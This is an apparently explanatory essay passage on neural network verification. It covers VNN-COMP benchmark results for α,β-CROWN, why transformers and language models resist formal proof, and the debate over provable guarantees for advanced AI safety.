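A benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and a team has little reason to vote for problems its own verifier can't handle. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one with collaborators.

The time limits average 141 seconds per problem. Verifiers would settle at least as many of these problems with longer limits, but short limits also lead proposers to choose problems that a verifier can settle in minutes.

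Many of the input sets are tiny. In MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, a classifier must still recognise an object after the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Many of the networks are also small. Nearly a third of all the problems come from a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all of these, and without them the share of problems it settled falls to 91%.

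Some proposers made their benchmarks harder on purpose, which lowers the share solved. For three sets of image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that a plain CROWN-style pass could verify. So 94% isn't an estimate of the share solved in any natural collection of questions. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left open, 190 come from five benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers.

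### What the winner settled

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
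| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The progress since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu. Reluplex took about 110 hours on the property about distant, slower aircraft and left four of the 45 networks undecided. α,β-CROWN now proves it for all 45 in about two seconds each on a machine with a graphics processor.

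The drone benchmark is about proving stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number, a little like an energy. If that number falls at every step throughout a region, the system settles at its target from anywhere in the region. The benchmark combines the controller, the Lyapunov function and the drone's motion into a single network, so that this decrease becomes an inequality on the network's output. The motion is represented by a small ReLU network trained to approximate the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the real equations only if the approximation error is also bounded.

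The competition's problems concern a single pass through a network, but a controller runs in a loop, in which each output changes the next input. Building the motion into the network also avoids this limit, because proving that a Lyapunov function falls over one step, from every state in the region, makes it unnecessary to follow the loop. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such loops directly (Sasaki et al., 2026).

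Each sentence classifier is a network with 128 hidden ReLUs that labels vectors a language model has produced from sentences. One decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. The proposers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting vectors. The specification is that the network labels every point in the box correctly. Most of these properties are false, but a counterexample is only a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof may not cover a new rewording, because its vector may fall outside the box. Proofs and counterexamples both apply only to the classifier, not to the language model.

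No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly 1 or −1. The perturbation radii go up to 15, and most of the properties are false.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

VGG16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the drone network, but four verifiers proved at least 15 of VGG16's 18 properties, while only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties of the drone network.

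Parameters in a linear layer add no relaxation error by themselves. About 103 million of VGG16's parameters belong to one fully connected layer, which has only 4,096 ReLUs. The set of inputs a property covers matters more than the number of parameters. Some of the VGG16 properties let one pixel change and others let every pixel change slightly, and a small enough change leaves most ReLUs stable. The drone properties cover whole regions of states, so more ReLUs can switch on and off. Some of the image generators in the competition have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs, and both leading verifiers settled 20 of those 21 problems.

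How a network is trained also affects how easily it can be verified. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for the standard-width network trained for ε = 2/255, but on only 1.34% for the same architecture trained for 8/255, even though the input sets are much larger. Training for the larger radius probably pushes the network harder towards stable neurons and tight interval bounds.

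Verification of a wider version of the 2/255 network timed out on 14.33% of the images. The wider network's verified accuracy is 60.28%, lower than the narrower network's 66.04%. But if all the unresolved images were robust, the wider network's true robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the narrower network's would be 72.6%, so we can't tell which is more robust.

### Properties beyond robustness

In 2021, most research in the field was on the robustness of image classifiers, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Work on other properties is fairly recent.

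An early exception was *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), by Chongli Qin, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind. One specification was that when a network predicts a pendulum's motion, the pendulum's energy must not increase. Energy depends on the square of the speed, so it isn't a linear function of the network's output. The researchers relaxed the specification along with the network.

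To see how this works on the small network, suppose the specification is a1² + a2² ≤ 5. The true maximum is 4, at points such as a1 = 2 and a2 = 0. The box allows both activations to be 2, which gives 8. But on the interval from 0 to 2, a² never rises above the straight line 2a, so

a1² + a2² ≤ 2(a1 + a2) = 2y.

The triangles give y ≤ 3, so the sum of squares is at most 6, which is still too high. The stronger cuts give y ≤ 2, so the sum is at most 4, which proves the specification.

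The power-grid benchmark has similar properties. A network predicts how much each generator should produce, and the prediction must satisfy the physical laws of the grid to within a tolerance. Those laws involve squares, sines and cosines, which the competition's older specification format could not express, so the proposers built the formulas into the network. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems.

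The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, removes much of the need for such workarounds. A specification can now contain nonlinear formulas, use the same network twice or refer to several networks. Four benchmarks in the competition's extended track require the new format. One of them contains nonlinear properties of an adaptive cruise control system. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of these properties and refuted 16.

Another has 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, all of them false, and four verifiers refuted every one. These results show that verifiers can handle two linked copies of a network, but not that they can prove monotonicity this way. The main track does have proofs of monotonicity, in a benchmark on networks for databases and video streaming. Some of its 194 properties require that a larger input never lowers the output, and α,β-CROWN proved them all.

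A third benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu, appears to compare pairs of networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four. Such comparisons can check that compressing or retraining a network has barely changed its behaviour. They are difficult because the computed bounds can greatly overestimate the difference between the networks. Suppose a compressed version of the small network computes ŷ = a1 + 0.9·a2 instead of a1 + a2. The outputs differ by 0.1·a2, which is at most 0.2. Intervals applied to each network separately allow a difference of 4. The triangle relaxation does better because both networks share the inputs, but it still allows 2. At the input (0, 0), it lets each ReLU output anything from 0 to 1, so both can be 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. To get 0.2, the verifier has to use the fact that matching neurons in the two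 networks always have equal outputs.

### How far transformers are from a proof

Language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector. A transformer's attention layers compute a score for each pair of tokens, and a function called softmax converts the scores to positive weights that add up to 1. Each token then receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the others.

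These steps are difficult to bound. For example, suppose two tokens both carry the value 10, and the difference between their scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weighted average is always 10 because the weights add up to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so it only shows that the average is between 5.4 and 14.6.

Attention also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by known weights. For example, if both factors are the same number x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 because it treats the factors as independent.

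*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that softmax and the usual normalisation layers cannot be encoded exactly in linear arithmetic, because they need exponentials and divisions. This rules out the exact linear solvers that can prove or disprove properties of small ReLU networks. The paper uses CROWN-style bounds instead and compares each proved radius with the radius at which an attack succeeds, which shows how loose the bound could be.

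The vision transformers at VNN-COMP are much simpler than the models people use. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, replace the normalisation layer with one that is easier to verify, and label about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team removed the easiest images before testing. The tool left 77 of the 200 properties undecided with a limit of 100 seconds and each pixel value changing by at most one brightness step.

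Researchers are trying to reach larger models with zonotopes. A zonotope writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the small network x1 and x2 can serve as the noise terms. A zonotope then keeps z1 + z2 = 2·x1 exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds one new term:

a1 = z1/2 + ½ + ½e1,  a2 = z2/2 + ½ + ½e2.

Adding these gives y = x1 + 1 + ½e1 + ½e2, which is at most 3, the same bound as the triangles give.

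Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen describe ZonoGPT, which they published in September 2026, as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Ladner and colleagues list it among the publications behind NeuralSAT. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA to pass zonotopes through language models, enclosing the output of each layer in turn. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) adds linear constraints and on/off variables to zonotopes so that they can follow softmax more closely. It bounds these sets with Lagrangian duality because the running time of the usual mixed-integer solvers can grow exponentially.

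*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives results for the full 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method tries to certify that the model's most likely next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change by up to ε. At ε = 0.002 it certified 40% of 50 samples. This is not a strict proof, because the method approximates the model by a linear function, estimates the error from experiments, and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54% of the samples, but some of its answers in the tests were wrong. With a factor of 2 there were no wrong answers in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

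The property also has little relevance to users. Replacing one word with another usually changes the numbers by much more than 0.002, so the certificate covers almost no change a person could make by typing.

Depth also makes verification harder. One way to bound a deep model is to bound how much each block of layers can magnify a change, then multiply those bounds. If each of GPT-2's 12 blocks can at most double a change, the bound for the whole model is a factor of 4,096, even if no input comes near that. Training could keep each block's factor small, as certified training does for image classifiers. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this would force attention to spread its weights evenly, when many tasks need the model to focus sharply on one token.

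Long texts do not always prevent verification. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies small recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal state. For some of these models, interval bounds certified between 38.5% and 59% of documents against synonym substitutions. When a model carries its state forward with non-negative factors, nothing cancels between steps, so this part of the computation meets the sign condition that makes interval bounds exact. In one such type of model, the certified radius for a single token grew by a median factor of 9.7 to 18 as the token moved from one to 1,024 steps away, because distant tokens have less influence.

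### Writing down what a language model should not do

For an image, the input set is a box around one picture. For a language model, we would often like a guarantee over every prompt, but there are too many to list. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try all of them. A verifier that uses the weights might avoid this, but only if someone can describe the set of prompts compactly, for example with a grammar.

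The output is harder to specify. "Token A scores higher than token B" is a linear inequality, but whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on its meaning, the rest of the conversation and what the reader already knows. Defining such an answer is difficult in the same way as defining a picture of a dog, but the stakes are higher. A second network could score answers for harmfulness, and the specification could require the score to stay below a threshold. The proof would then depend on the second network's accuracy, because a harmful answer that it wrongly scored below the threshold would still satisfy the specification.

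Some researchers pursue more limited goals. One goal, in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), is formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of rare unsafe outputs instead of ruling them out. Someone still has to decide which outputs count as unsafe.

A proof about a whole system would also have to connect the network to the system's other parts. People usually build such proofs in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing out a network in one may crash the prover, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters.

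### The argument over formal guarantees for advanced AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling, because no system, however intelligent, can do what a correct proof rules out. In their plan, AI tools work out what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets its specification, so they don't expect to have to bound a huge network neuron by neuron. Such a proof may be too hard for people to find, but a short program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

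*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general framework. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in that model. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm. The drone benchmark has the same parts on a small scale, with the imitation network as the world model and the Lyapunov condition as the specification.

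In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Nobody has a good enough model of human biology, or enough data about living people, to prove that a new molecule will harm no one, and Dickson doesn't expect AI to supply either soon. He adds that a certificate can't show that a particular machine is running the certified system, so someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

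I find this objection strong against guarantees about harm in general and much weaker against narrow ones.
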